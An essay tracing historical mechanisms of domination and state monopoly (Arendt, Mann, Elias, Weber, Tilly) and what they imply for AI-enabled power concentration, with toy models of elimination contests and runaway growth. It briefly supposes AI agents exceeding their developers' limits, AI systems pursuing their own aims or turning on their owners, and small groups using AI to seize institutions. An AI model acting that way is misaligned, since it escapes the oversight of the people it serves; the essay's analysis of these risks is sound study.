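# Historical mechanisms of total domination and what they imply for AI-enabled concentration of power

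## Total domination and the question about AI

Total domination is the political theorist Hannah Arendt's term for rule that tries to abolish its subjects' capacity to act independently. Most dictators want only to stop opposition. Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany, developed the idea in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) from two cases, Germany under Hitler and the Soviet Union under Stalin. Both regimes claimed all armed force for themselves, administered people in bulk, watched them and kept them isolated from one another. To do this, they needed very large numbers of clerks, policemen, informers, soldiers and guards. The need for so many people is a very old limit on rulers. If artificial intelligence can do those people's work, the limit might weaken or disappear. Whether it would depends on which work the machines can do and how much the limit ever constrained rulers.

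### From tyranny to total domination

In *Origins*, Arendt argued that the attempt at total domination went furthest in the concentration camps, and she described it in three steps. The camp authorities first put prisoners outside the law, so that what happened to them bore no relation to anything they had done. Next they left prisoners no decent choice, for example by making one decide which of several others would die. Finally they wore away prisoners' individuality, through the transports, the shaved heads and the torture, until prisoners only reacted in predictable ways. Nobody ran a whole country this way, but Arendt claimed that the camps showed what the regimes were aiming at.

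An ordinary tyrant stops far short of total domination. He breaks up parties and assemblies but mostly leaves family, work and belief alone, so long as nobody organises. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) distinguished dictators who rely on violence, who attack their enemies, from totalitarian leaders, who also attack their friends because they fear any group that can act together. Eventually, even the executioners become victims. The terror reaches full force only in a population that has already lost every kind of organised opposition, a condition she called atomisation.

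It also harms the regime that imposes it. She thought that Stalin's functionaries gave up the terror after his death because they saw it leading to "a paralysis of the whole country". This is a conjecture about their motives, made without Soviet documents to support it. It matters, though, because it places the weak point of total domination in the regime's continuing need for the people it had disabled.

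Totalitarianism, in Arendt's usage, is the form of government that pursues total domination through ideology and terror. Political scientists wanted criteria that they could check case by case. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), listed six features:

- an official ideology that covers all of life
- a single mass party, usually under one man
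- a system of police terror
- a near-monopoly of mass communication
- a near-monopoly of weapons
- central direction of the economy

They sensibly insisted on the combination, because almost any modern state claims the weapons and many democracies have directed their economies in wartime. But the list only describes instruments of control, and historians have been sceptical about how much control those instruments produced. Hans Mommsen, a historian of Nazi Germany, called Hitler in some respects a weak dictator, at the head of rival agencies that nobody coordinated. Sheila Fitzpatrick and other social historians of the Soviet Union found that citizens petitioned, dodged and bargained under Stalin, and that the central leadership often had a poor idea of what its provincial officials were doing. These findings don't make the regimes less murderous, but they do mean that total domination describes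 an aim, which the regimes came near in the camps and never reached across a whole society.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

The obstacles to total domination were partly logistical. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups", meaning groups whose base lies outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into civil society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. A ruler can have much of one and little of the other.

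The Chinese emperor is a clear case of the mismatch between formal power and practical reach. As Son of Heaven he "owned" the whole of China and could in principle do what he liked with anyone in it. Mann compares such rulers to a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded, provided the person is at hand. People out of the ruler's sight were fairly safe. Soldiers can supervise daily behaviour only close to their lines of communication, and only where the land yields enough surplus to support them. Further out, an army can punish a district that withholds tribute, but it can't stay to supervise the people there.

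The Soviet leadership also had considerable freedom to decide, and it had systems of communication, surveillance and accounting that Mann describes as similar to those Western capitalist firms had pioneered. A modern state, whatever its politics, can tax wages at source, retrieve records on almost everyone and enforce its will nearly anywhere within the day.

Crossing the two scales gave Mann four types of state:

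| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: present-day capitalist democracies |
| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly |

The "roughly" matters because Mann thought that both regimes probably lost some infrastructural reach by being so despotic. He remarked that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He made this comparison in a parenthesis and gave no figures, which a claim that large needs. Still, it is consistent with Arendt's remark about paralysis.

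Mann found that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has fluctuated. He also found almost no technique of control that inherently belongs to states. Scribes in Mesopotamian temple storehouses used early writing to record who owed what, and for a time writing strengthened despotic empires. Then traders and village priests adopted the alphabet, which strengthened the empires' rivals. Mann concluded that states generally fail to keep their logistical inventions to themselves.

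If that holds for AI, any advantage it gives a ruler would be temporary. But it may not hold, because although a thief can copy an AI model onto a disk, much as a scribe could take knowledge of the alphabet with him, the thief can't take the data centres that run a million copies of the model. Techniques also pass to rulers. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), an article about the United States, raises the possibility that infrastructural power is used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. A democracy's registers and networks would then serve whoever took control of them.

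Both kinds of power require armed force under a single power's control, officials who follow rules and keep written records, and obedience from both the soldiers and the officials. The sociologist Norbert Elias traced the control of armed force to a monopoly mechanism, in which competition among similar powers tends to leave one of them in control. Max Weber described such officials in his writing on bureaucracy.

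### The people a ruler cannot do without

The claim that every ruler depends on cooperation, and that the people who cooperate can therefore limit him, is much older than the word totalitarian. Around 1550, the young Étienne de La Boétie asked in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (translated by Harry Kurz, 1942) how a tyrant with two eyes and two hands could hold down a million people. He answered that the tyrant spies on his subjects with their own eyes and beats them with their own arms. He therefore thought they could free themselves without violence: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

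This is poor practical advice, because a man who stops serving while his neighbours carry on achieves little beyond his own punishment. David Hume supplied the missing step two centuries later in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*. He wrote that one man's bodily strength reaches only a short way, and that the remainder of a tyrant's power must rest either on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". People may therefore obey a ruler they all loathe, less from consent than because each expects the others to obey.

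La Boétie made a better argument in Part III of the *Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, where he turned from the million subjects to the chain of command. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear. Six hundred profit under them and in turn maintain six thousand, whom they put in charge of provinces and finances. The chain continues downward until millions depend on it. He thought the armed guards at the palace were mostly ceremonial, and claimed that Roman emperors' own archers had killed more of them than they had saved.

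Hume took armed men more seriously than La Boétie did. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his mamluks or praetorians, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". La Boétie thought a share of the loot kept such men loyal. Hume thought loot could not come first, because nobody looks to a ruler for rewards unless his authority is already established or at least expected. He thought the rewards depended on beliefs about the government's general benefits and about who has a right to power and property.

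Arendt gave the claim its modern form by distinguishing power from violence, which most writers had treated as the same thing. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which always requires numbers, whereas violence requires implements and can, up to a point, do without numbers. A government always has better weapons than its subjects, but this advantage lasts only as long as the army and the police are willing to use them. In the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, weapons changed hands within hours. Even slaveholders, whom their slaves always outnumbered, relied less on superior weapons than on solidarity with one another.

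Arendt did not think that refusal by the ruled always succeeds. She wrote that if Gandhi had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany, the result would have been massacre and submission. This narrows the claim considerably, because it means that a ruler is limited mainly by the soldiers and police who would have to carry out the massacre. How often they have refused is an empirical question.

Arendt wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone, and that even the totalitarian ruler needs his secret police and its informers. She allowed one exception. Robot soldiers would eliminate the human factor and might permit one man at a push button to destroy anyone he pleased, and this "could change this fundamental ascendancy of power over violence". She wrote those words in her 1969 essay and kept them in *On Violence*, the book that grew out of it. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The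 Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) opens with the passage from the book. Elsewhere in the essay, she repeated a forecast that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years. That forecast was wrong, which is a reason to be careful with dates.

Roger Berkowitz, who wrote the Hannah Arendt Center piece, applied the remark to drones. He acknowledged that no tyrant is fully autonomous, since somebody has to build, program and maintain the machines, but replied that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can. His reply seems right about conscience but incomplete, because it doesn't address the technicians' power to stop the machines. A few technicians whom nobody can replace could stop a drone fleet more easily than a few infantrymen could stop an army. Much therefore depends on whether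 the technicians remain irreplaceable.

### AI-enabled power concentration

Drones take over one job in La Boétie's chain, but the larger worry is that AI takes over most of them. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses "AI-enabled power concentration" for a situation in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. No ruler in history met that standard, and as she notes, no single institution meets it today. A slightly weaker definition, in which a very small number of people come to make *most* important decisions because they control advanced AI, is more useful for comparison with the past. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists the same danger as "human takeover" and distinguishes it from the risk that AI systems themselves overpower humanity.

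Hadshar argues that AI could concentrate power by replacing human labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Anyone who attempts something on that scale has to convince a great many people that it is good, or at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove that need. Its owners might then use it to seize existing institutions, or grow so rich that those institutions stopped mattering, while everyone else lost the ability to see what was happening and coordinate against it. Hadshar expects these processes to reinforce one another. If machines did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would be ineffective, since people would have no labour to withhold and no force to exert. Such a ruler would also lose nothing from the kind of paralysis that Arendt thought had frightened Stalin's functionaries.

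She also gives reasons why none of this may happen. AI may turn out less capable than she fears, or several developers may keep pace with one another. Electorates, civil society and the media will fight to keep the power they have. And people who want to seize power may hesitate to rely on machines that could turn on them. This last point is a new version of Hume's praetorian problem, because a ruler who relies on AI as his guard may be unable to verify its loyalty.

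Concentrated power and total domination can also exist without each other. Hadshar observes that rulers who were certain of keeping power permanently would lose a rational motive for censorship and torture, and might choose to let everyone live in great comfort. People could then live without surveillance and still have no say in anything that mattered. A regime could also totally dominate its own population while remaining one of nearly two hundred governments. Both problems depend on other people's cooperation, and history can help us understand that dependence.

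AI can now do some of the work that once required people. As of October 2026, AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can complete software and office tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. They write and test code, read and sort documents in bulk, and can run in large numbers at once. They are less reliable on long, open-ended work, where people still set the aims and often have to step in, and they do not always stay within the limits their developers set.

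Automation of physical work lags well behind, so for now AI affects the work of clerks and censors more than that of guards. No robot force can search an apartment block, escort prisoners or hold back a crowd without many people alongside it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a similar unevenness in research, with faster gains where reasoning and simulation suffice than where people must wait for slow or costly experiments.

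### A test for transfer

To judge whether a historical mechanism of control carries over to AI, one can put five questions to it:

1. What did the mechanism take in (money, recruits, names, reports)?
2. What did it produce?
3. Which human work did it run on?
4. Where did it break?
5. Does AI change that point?

The last two matter most, because AI may do a job faster and more cheaply without fixing a mechanism that failed for another reason. Better record-keeping, for example, would not have stopped a Roman emperor's archers from turning on him. AI may remove the cause of failure, leave it in place or add a new one. It also matters whether a system can only do the work in a trial or already does it at scale, and whether it does so for the ruler or for someone else.

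A palace guard such as the archers received pay, privileges and recruits, and provided protection and a show of force. It depended on armed men who stood close to the ruler, and it failed when some of them decided to kill him. Replacing them with machines would remove that danger only if the machines obeyed reliably and nobody who trained, updated or repaired them could turn them against the ruler. Otherwise, the danger would shift to the people who run the machines. Because there would be fewer of them than guards, the ruler could watch and pay them more easily, but each could do him more harm.

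## How force and taxation became monopolies

A ruler can rely on a palace guard only if nobody else in the territory has a bigger army. In western Europe around the year 1000, very few rulers were in that position. Any warrior who held land could build a castle, keep armed followers, judge disputes and attack his neighbours. By the late eighteenth century, most European monarchs had permanent professional armies, funded by regular taxes, that nobody inside their borders could match. They had acquired a monopoly of force, meaning a state's successful claim to be the only body in its territory that may use or license violence.

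Norbert Elias explained this change in the second volume of *The Civilizing Process* (1939). *The Theory of the Civilizing Process and Its Discontents* (Goudsblom 1994) points out that Elias took the idea of a monopoly of force from Max Weber, but dropped Weber's condition that the force be legitimate and added taxation. He saw the two monopolies as inseparable, because taxes pay for soldiers and soldiers secure the taxes, so a ruler who loses one monopoly soon loses the other.

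### Elimination contests

Elias's account begins with a growing population and a shortage of land. Every lord knew that if he didn't take the district next door, a rival might take it and become too strong to resist, so expansion could be purely defensive. Elias called the resulting fights elimination contests, because a loser dropped out and usually became dependent on a winner.

The monopoly mechanism is a repeated contest for something scarce. When many units of similar strength compete freely for it, some will probably win. The winners then have more land and men, and they compete against fewer rivals. In the limiting case, one unit ends up with everything and all the others depend on it.

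To see how quickly this can happen, suppose 16 lords each hold one unit of land and fight in pairs, and each winner takes the loser's land.

| Rounds fought | Independent lordships | Land held by each | Lords who have lost their independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 15 |

A winner would eventually emerge even if a coin toss settled every fight, so the winner doesn't need any special talent. Elias thought it extremely unlikely that the lords could hold each other off forever. If each of the eight fights in the first round has only a 10% chance of a decisive result in any generation, the chance that all eight are still undecided after ten generations is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600.

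Coalitions can interrupt the process. If four lordships of four units remain and one lord conquers a neighbour, the holdings become 8, 4 and 4. The two smaller lords can match the largest by allying, and then nobody can safely attack. Elias knew that weaker powers often combined, but he thought it made little difference in the end, because victorious allies would divide the loser's land and then fight each other. This seems too quick. An ally who fears his partner may prefer to leave the beaten lord in place as a counterweight, and then three lordships can coexist for a long time. But the allies have to combine before one lord holds more than 8 of the 16 units, because after that he is larger than all the others together.

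Quick imitation can stop the process too. Suppose several lords hold equal amounts of land, and one gets siege guns that let him beat any lord without them. If each conquest takes five years, he has time for four conquests if his neighbours need twenty years to copy the guns, but none if they need two. But imitation removes only the technical advantage. A lord who has already absorbed four neighbours still has five times the land of a rival with the same guns.

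The historian Geoffrey Barraclough thought Elias's scheme mechanical and titled his 1982 review of the second volume "Clockwork History". Elias had invited the criticism by writing that the mechanism, once in motion, proceeds like clockwork. Linklater and Mennell (2010), in *Norbert Elias, The Civilizing Process*, call Barraclough's reading obtuse. They reply that Elias meant something like a clockwork toy, which runs across the carpet until it hits an obstacle, and that he repeatedly wrote of probabilities and variations.

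The details of Elias's history support reading his mechanism as a tendency towards fewer and larger units that does not predict who wins or when. The Capetians, who became kings of France, began with a home territory smaller than the English lands of the Norman duke and about the size of Brandenburg in the German empire. Brandenburg needed five or six centuries before it could compete with the empire's older principalities, whereas the Capetians joined the fight for supremacy early, with help from the Church. Elias attributed much of the difference to the German empire being larger and more varied than France, and therefore harder to hold together. This reading is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it also weakens it. If any obstacle can stop the mechanism, then most of the explanation lies in the obstacles, which Elias wrote about less systematically.

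The American sociologist Charles Tilly had a different complaint. In a 1993 interview that Goudsblom quotes, he accused Elias of teleology, meaning that he explained earlier events by later ones, and of ignoring all the "counterhistories". Goudsblom answers that Elias started from a known outcome and looked for the earlier conditions without which it could not have happened. Elias also wrote elsewhere that any outcome is only one of many that were possible, and he later described Nazism as a regression into barbarism, so he can hardly have believed that history moves in only one direction. Goudsblom seems right that Elias's reasoning was not teleological. The charge of ignoring counterhistories is harder to dismiss, because Elias drew mainly on France, England and Germany, and Goudsblom concedes that Elias called the Western case unique without comparing it in detail with any other.

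### Money, soldiers and salaries

After winning these contests, a conqueror still had to keep the land. In an economy with little money, he could pay his followers only by giving them some of it. Each follower then had his own income, his own armed men and a local base from which he or his heirs could defy the centre. Rulers therefore gathered land by conquest and broke it up again to reward their followers, a cycle that Elias thought explained much of feudal history.

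Money ended the cycle because a king who collected taxes in coin could pay his officials salaries instead of granting them land. He could stop a disobedient official's salary, whereas he might have had to send an army to take back land. Kings also used the money to hire mercenaries and infantry. As firearms slowly improved, common foot soldiers became superior to the smaller number of nobles on horseback, so kings needed the nobles' military service less and less. Linklater and Mennell describe the result as a loop in which military power secured more taxes, which paid for more military power.

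Venetian envoys who reported on France were surprised that its government first decided what it wanted to spend and then levied enough tax to cover it. In Venice, the central government's power to tax had firm limits.

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Tilly argued that rulers fought to hold off or defeat competitors, and that to fight they had to tax their subjects and deal with lenders. National states emerged from these efforts. Like Elias, Tilly thought hardly anyone had set out to create them, but he gave far more weight than Elias did to creditors and to popular resistance, which forced rulers to accept limits on what they did. He admitted that his essay offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", but he drew on years of work on the French state.

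He also described how the great lords were disarmed, in more practical terms than Elias did. The Tudors broke up the English lords' private armies, demolished their fortresses, discouraged them from settling quarrels by violence and weakened their hold over their tenants. They moved more cautiously on the Scottish border, where the Percy and Dacre families threatened the Crown but also protected it from invasion. In France, Cardinal Richelieu declared a royal monopoly of force in the 1620s, but it took about fifty years to become a reality. The nobles raised armies again during the Fronde, the revolts of the mid-century.

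Before the French Revolution, every European government still ruled ordinary people through local magnates rather than its own staff. These magnates had wide discretion in their districts and might join a rebellion. Governments reduced their dependence on them by posting officials in local communities and creating police forces that answered to the government. States therefore monopolized force well before they gained the infrastructural power that Mann described.

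Tilly borrowed a calculation from the economic historian Frederic Lane, who regarded governments as sellers of protection. If a prince can hold off enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, and can extract 75 million in taxes, he keeps 25 million as tribute. Lane thought the production of violence had large economies of scale, which favours a single producer. He also thought that who benefited depended on who owned the government. A self-interested monarch would maximise the tribute, while managers who owned the government would keep its costs high to pay themselves well. If citizens really owned it, they would want both low.

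### The royal mechanism

A king with a large salaried staff and many taxpayers depends on many people. Louis XIV relied far more than Charlemagne on money from across his territory, yet historians call Louis the absolute monarch. In *O procesu civilizace II*, Elias explained this by what he called the royal mechanism, in which a ruler gains power when rival groups balance each other.

In France, the nobility and the bourgeoisie, the wealthy townspeople, competed for offices and privileges, but both lived off a social order that an all-out fight would have ruined. They were too hostile to compromise regularly and too evenly matched for either to win. Each feared even the smallest gain by the other and relied on the king to prevent it. Kings protected the bourgeoisie while the warrior nobles were the main threat, then shifted towards the nobles once the bourgeoisie had become the rising force.

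Court life made the nobles more dependent on the king. *Time and Taboo, Civilisation and Science*, an early overview of Elias's work, describes how nobles at Versailles had to spend as their rank required, which ruined many of them unless the king helped. They could not spend less without giving up their noble status.

The mechanism failed in England, which Elias thought was the only country of the period where nobles and bourgeoisie found common ground against the king. The territory was compact, and the administration that William the Conqueror set up had given landowners across the country similar interests and regular contact with each other. The contrast fits the theory, but one exception among so few countries can't confirm it.

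The royal mechanism differs from the atomisation that Arendt described. Hitler and Stalin broke up groups that could act together, whereas a king in Louis's position needed rival groups to stay intact and roughly equal in power. He could get much obedience this way without terror, but he could never ignore the groups or let one collapse.

A similar balance could help a government that deals with AI companies. If several developers of similar strength all want its contracts, permits and electricity, none can easily refuse its terms, because a competitor would accept them. A single dominant developer would have much more bargaining power. A government that wants to stay in charge therefore has a reason to preserve competition among developers.

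### From private to public monopoly

Elias divided the history of monopolies into two phases. In the first, contests concentrate land, soldiers and money in a few hands, and the winner treats them as family property. In the second, control passes from the winner to wider groups, until the monopoly becomes public.

The more a ruler accumulates, the less of it he can oversee himself, and the more people he needs to guard and administer it. No single clerk or tax collector has much power over him, but together they do. Linklater and Mennell quote Elias as saying that rulers became "dependent on their dependents". A ruler could ignore this constraint and follow his own inclinations, but sooner or later the administration would run into trouble and resist him.

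Elias's best example is the state budget. A medieval ruler paid for hunting, clothes and gifts out of the same income as mercenaries and castles, and nobody distinguished his private spending from public spending. The absolutist French kings still didn't separate the two in their budgets. Later, the head of state received a fixed allowance like any other official, and separate rules governed the rest of the budget.

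When land was the main form of wealth, a ruler's servants gained power by breaking off pieces of the monopoly of force and taxation for themselves. In a money economy with highly specialised labour, the pieces were of little use on their own, so people fought over who would control the whole. Linklater and Mennell cite the historian Pieter Spierenburg, who observed that the French revolutionaries never challenged the state's monopoly and only wanted to share possession of it. Spierenburg argues that in the United States democracy arrived before an effective monopoly had formed, and that many Americans have never wholly accepted one.

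Elias later used the broader term "functional democratisation" for this levelling. It is the tendency for differences in power to shrink as people come to depend on one another for more and more specialised work. Elias did not mean elections, and wrote that the shift can take place "in one-party systems as well as in multi-party systems" (quoted in Wouters, 2016, *Functional Democratisation and Disintegration as Side-Effects of Differentiation and Integration Processes*). Even if engineers and clerks never vote, a party secretary who needs millions of them has to take some account of them.

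Stephen Mennell, who otherwise defends Elias, thinks the opposite trend, which he calls functional de-democratisation, has recently been very strong. He points to growing inequality of wealth within countries. Wouters replies that Mennell never makes clear what is functional about it, and that equality and inequality can grow together as societies become more complex. Large organisations need longer hierarchies, and some groups lose their function altogether, as handloom weavers did when factories adopted mechanical looms.

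Elias had allowed for such losses, which makes his general trend hard to test, because almost any rise in inequality could count as a temporary exception. His narrower claim, that groups which lost their function also lost power, is more useful. It implies that the levelling depends on whether other people still need what a group does.

### If the officials were machines

AI could break the second phase by ending rulers' dependence on their staff. Kings depended on clerks, tax inspectors and police, who could negotiate their pay, form their own opinions of the government and do their jobs badly. If AI agents did that work, these people would lose the power it gave them, much as the weavers did. In Lane's arithmetic, if machines cut the cost of control from 50 million pounds to 10 million and taxes stayed at 75 million, the prince's tribute would rise from 25 million to 65 million, with far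 fewer managers to claim a share of it.

Some of this dependence would remain. A ruler could not read the work of a million AI agents, just as he could not read that of a million clerks, so he would need other systems or people to check and summarise it. He would also depend on any technicians who were hard to replace, as the owner of a drone fleet would. But a bargain between the ruler and a few hundred engineers might leave everyone else with nothing. In Elias's terms, the monopoly would then belong to an oligarchy without ever having become public.

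The contrast between salaries and land grants applies well to AI. If a ruler runs all his AI agents in data centres he controls, he can switch off any that misbehave, much as a king could stop a salary. Giving a governor or general a copy of the model and the hardware to run it is closer to a land grant, and the ruler may need force to get it back. He may also need force to regain control of an AI system that controls its own hardware and money. If such a system pursued its own aims, the ruler would still depend on those who serve him, but that dependence would not benefit the public.

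Machine officials would therefore remove the main pressure that made monopolies public in Elias's account, provided that they could do nearly all the work and remained obedient. AI can't yet do nearly all the work, least of all physical enforcement. Replacing only some officials could still weaken the rest considerably, because strikers have less leverage when machines can keep half the office running. Subjects' ability to bargain over taxes and army service is a separate constraint on the ruler, and it would weaken only if the ruler also stopped needing their money and soldiers.

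### Do AI developers face an elimination contest?

Several companies now compete to build the most capable AI models, and governments have a growing interest in the outcome. Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models of their time, resemble Elias's lords in some respects. They have broadly similar strengths, and each fears falling too far behind a rival to catch up. Each generation of models has tended to need more computing power (compute), and the rising cost keeps out newcomers. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which buy the compute for still better models, in a loop like the one between taxes and soldiers.

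Automated research could strengthen this feedback loop. If a developer's models speed up the development of its next models, the company with the best models also makes the fastest progress, and a small lead can grow. For now the loop is incomplete, because people still choose the research questions and judge the results, and experiments need scarce compute however quickly an AI agent can write the code.

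The differences from a medieval contest are just as important. A lord who lost a battle lost his land to the winner, whereas a developer with a disappointing model keeps its data centres and most of its staff, and may find investors to fund another attempt. The supply of compute is also growing, while land was fixed, and Elias thought the pace of concentration depended on the scarcity of the contested resource. Companies also compete under the state's monopoly of force. Elias contrasted medieval lords, who fought with weapons, with nineteenth-century businesses, which could use only economic means because the state had reserved violence for itself. A government can break up a developer or take it over, but nobody could do the same to the strongest lord. Rivalry between states that each back their own developers is closer to the original mechanism, because no higher authority stands over the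 states.

Imitation is also fast. Open models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone with suitable hardware to run, trail the best closed models by months, whereas medieval rulers could sometimes keep an advantage for decades. This short lag gives a leading AI developer little time to turn better technique into lasting control. If it raises prices or refuses service, its customers can run an adequate open model instead.

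The leader's advantage can still grow even if open models stay a constant six months behind. If the relevant capability doubles every year, that lag puts the leader about 1.4 times ahead. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would put the leader 64 times ahead. Developers of open models also copy only the technique, as the neighbours who copied siege guns did, so the leader keeps its advantage in data centres.

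The present competition is therefore only partly an elimination contest. High costs drive out small competitors, but diffusion and new investment keep several large ones in the field. The competition would resemble an elimination contest much more closely if research ran mostly without people and if compute, rather than ideas, were the main limit on progress. The leader's advantage would then be its compute, which rivals could not copy.

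### A worldwide monopoly of force

Elias expected elimination contests to continue among national states because, like the lords before them, states had no authority above them. Linklater and Mennell report his view that these contests might not end until a "worldwide monopoly of physical force" pacified all of humanity. He regarded this as a possibility, and he also gave reasons why large units break up. Charles V's empire overreached and went bankrupt, and in the 1930s Elias already thought the British Empire dangerously large. After the Second World War, he observed that the struggle for supremacy, previously fought within regions, had become global.

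Elias also saw why the last rounds of conquest might be harder than the earlier ones. A medieval conqueror could take his neighbour's fields. In *O procesu civilizace II*, Elias pointed out that a modern victor wants to destroy his enemy's industry but also needs it, because both countries' factories belong to one system of production. War has therefore become riskier even for the winner, and nuclear weapons have since greatly increased that risk.

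An actor with advanced AI might avoid the war altogether by outgrowing the rest of the world. Hadshar worries that AI's owners could grow so rich that existing institutions stop mattering. At the largest scale, one country or company could produce more than everyone else combined. This doesn't happen easily under ordinary growth. If every economy grows at the same rate, a country with a third of world output still has a third a century later. But if machines can design and build more machines, a larger economy might grow faster because it is larger, and an initial lead would then widen by itself.

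The simplest version makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If Y is output and k is a constant, then

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

Suppose a leader starts with an output of 2, four rivals start with 1 each, and k is 0.25 per year. The leader initially grows at 50% a year and each rival at 25%. After one year the leader has 4 and the rivals have 5.3 between them. After eighteen months the leader has 8 and the rivals have 6.4 between them. The leader's share of total output has risen from a third to more than half, though it has taken nothing from its rivals.

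The formula can't hold for long, because it makes output infinite after two years, and real economies would run short of energy, materials and time well before that. The argument requires only that growth accelerate until the leader passes the halfway mark. Nobody has seen an economy behave like this, and physical industry may be far slower to automate than research.

Coalitions matter here as they did among the 16 lords. If the four rivals pooled all their research, factories and markets and grew as a single economy, they would start with 4 against the leader's 2. After six months they would have 8 and the leader about 2.7. The argument therefore assumes that the rivals stay divided. It also assumes that the leader keeps its improvements to itself, and that the rivals don't attack its data centres or cut off its supplies while they are still stronger. A leader that buys its chips or raw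 materials abroad would be vulnerable to a cutoff for much of this period.

A leader that overcame these obstacles would also escape the restraint that Elias saw in modern war, because its self-sufficient machine economy would have little need for anyone else's factories. On Elias's account, even a worldwide monopoly could eventually have become public, as the French one did, because its holder would have needed so many people to run it, but a leader that had outgrown the rest of the world with machine labour would not need them.

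## How bureaucracies carry out orders and report back

A ruler with a monopoly of force can punish almost anyone, but he still needs people to act on his decisions in places he never visits and to tell him what is happening there. Modern states give both jobs to a bureaucracy, an organisation of permanent offices in which trained, salaried officials follow written rules. On the whole, bureaucracies have been much better at carrying out orders than at reporting truthfully to the ruler.

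### What makes an order executable

For most of history, large states had no permanent offices. In the chapter *Bureaucracy* of *Economy and Society*, Weber pointed out that rulers of ancient and medieval empires gave their most important business to personal trustees, companions and court servants, whose powers were vague and lasted only as long as the task. Suppose one of these rulers wants to tax every chimney in the country. He has to find a man for each district, explain the tax and trust him to collect it, and the next year he has to start again.

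Each of Weber's features of bureaucracy removes part of this work. Because jurisdictions are fixed, the king can send his order to the district tax offices, which already have the duty to collect and the legal power to compel payment. Because officials apply general rules, one definition of a chimney can be used in a million cases. The files record who owes what, so a new official can take over when another dies, and an inspector can check the work of both. The hierarchy gives every office a supervisor. Householders can appeal to the supervisor against a local official's decision, and the supervisor learns something about that official's conduct from their appeals. Because officials are trained, two who have never met will assess the same house in about the same way. And since they work full time for a salary, they don't have to fit the king's business around their own or live off what they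 collect.

Weber compared bureaucracy to machine production and older kinds of administration to handwork. He thought that unpaid local notables, who governed in their spare time, worked more slowly and less uniformly, and often cost more in the end. He was describing a pure type, and he said that real administrations nearly always mix it with something older. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, argues that later readers wrongly turned his model into another name for traditional bureaucracy. Even an imperfect bureaucracy lets a few people at the top act on millions, and it puts moral distance between officials and the people they harm.

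### An apparatus for any master

Unlike a vassal, who was loyal to his lord, a modern official is loyal to his office. Weber concluded that the apparatus is therefore "easily made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control over it" (in the fuller text of the chapter, in *Theoretical Genealogies*, part of an anthology on the state). An occupying army only has to replace the top officials, because those below them have salaries and a habit of obedience, and everyone, including the enemy, needs the administration to keep running. Bismarck spent years reducing his ministers to dependents and was surprised when they carried on calmly after he resigned. Weber expected coups to replace revolutions because capturing the old apparatus was so much easier than building a new one.

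Capture can fail, however. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers seized Berlin's government quarter and proclaimed a new government. Many senior civil servants refused to work for it, the central bank would not pay out money on Kapp's signature, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up within days. The strike probably did more to defeat him than the civil servants did, but they asked whether Kapp had any right to give them orders, a question that Weber's phrase about gaining control leaves out.

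An automated payment system normally checks only whether a person has the right credentials. Designers could make it require approval from several independent bodies, such as a court and a parliament. That would help only as long as someone seizing power couldn't change the software.

Even a legitimate ruler depends on what his officials know. Weber wrote that any ruler, whether a king, a parliament or the people, is a dilettante facing experts, and that officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge secret. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, his officials treated them as an amateur's passing notions and ignored them. The landowners who would have lost their serfs surely played a part too. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in one respect the most helpless ruler of all, because he can learn what his officials are doing only from the officials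 themselves, while a constitutional king can also learn it from public criticism.

Rulers found partial remedies. Some set up councils where experts had to argue in front of them and so exposed one another's omissions. Some hired officials who had no private wealth and therefore depended on keeping their posts. In Persia, the government ordered telegraph officials to report provincial events directly to the Shah, bypassing the local authorities, and gave everyone the right to complain to him by telegraph.

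Weber also argued that being indispensable doesn't by itself give officials power, since slaves were just as indispensable in slave economies and had none. This complicates Elias's claim that rulers became dependent on their dependents. Officials plausibly had power because they had knowledge the ruler needed and couldn't check, and because they could quietly delay what they disliked. If so, replacing officials with machines strengthens the ruler only when he can check the machines' work better than he could check the officials'.

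### How much of an order survives

Some of an order's intent is also lost as it passes down the layers of an organisation, even when nobody means to obstruct it. This is called control loss. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, represented it with a single number, α, the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out.

If each layer passes on a share α of what it receives, then α of the intent remains after one layer, α × α after two, and αⁿ after n. The number of layers depends on how many subordinates each superior has. With s subordinates each, n layers below the top reach sⁿ people, so a front line of N people needs

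n = log N / log s.

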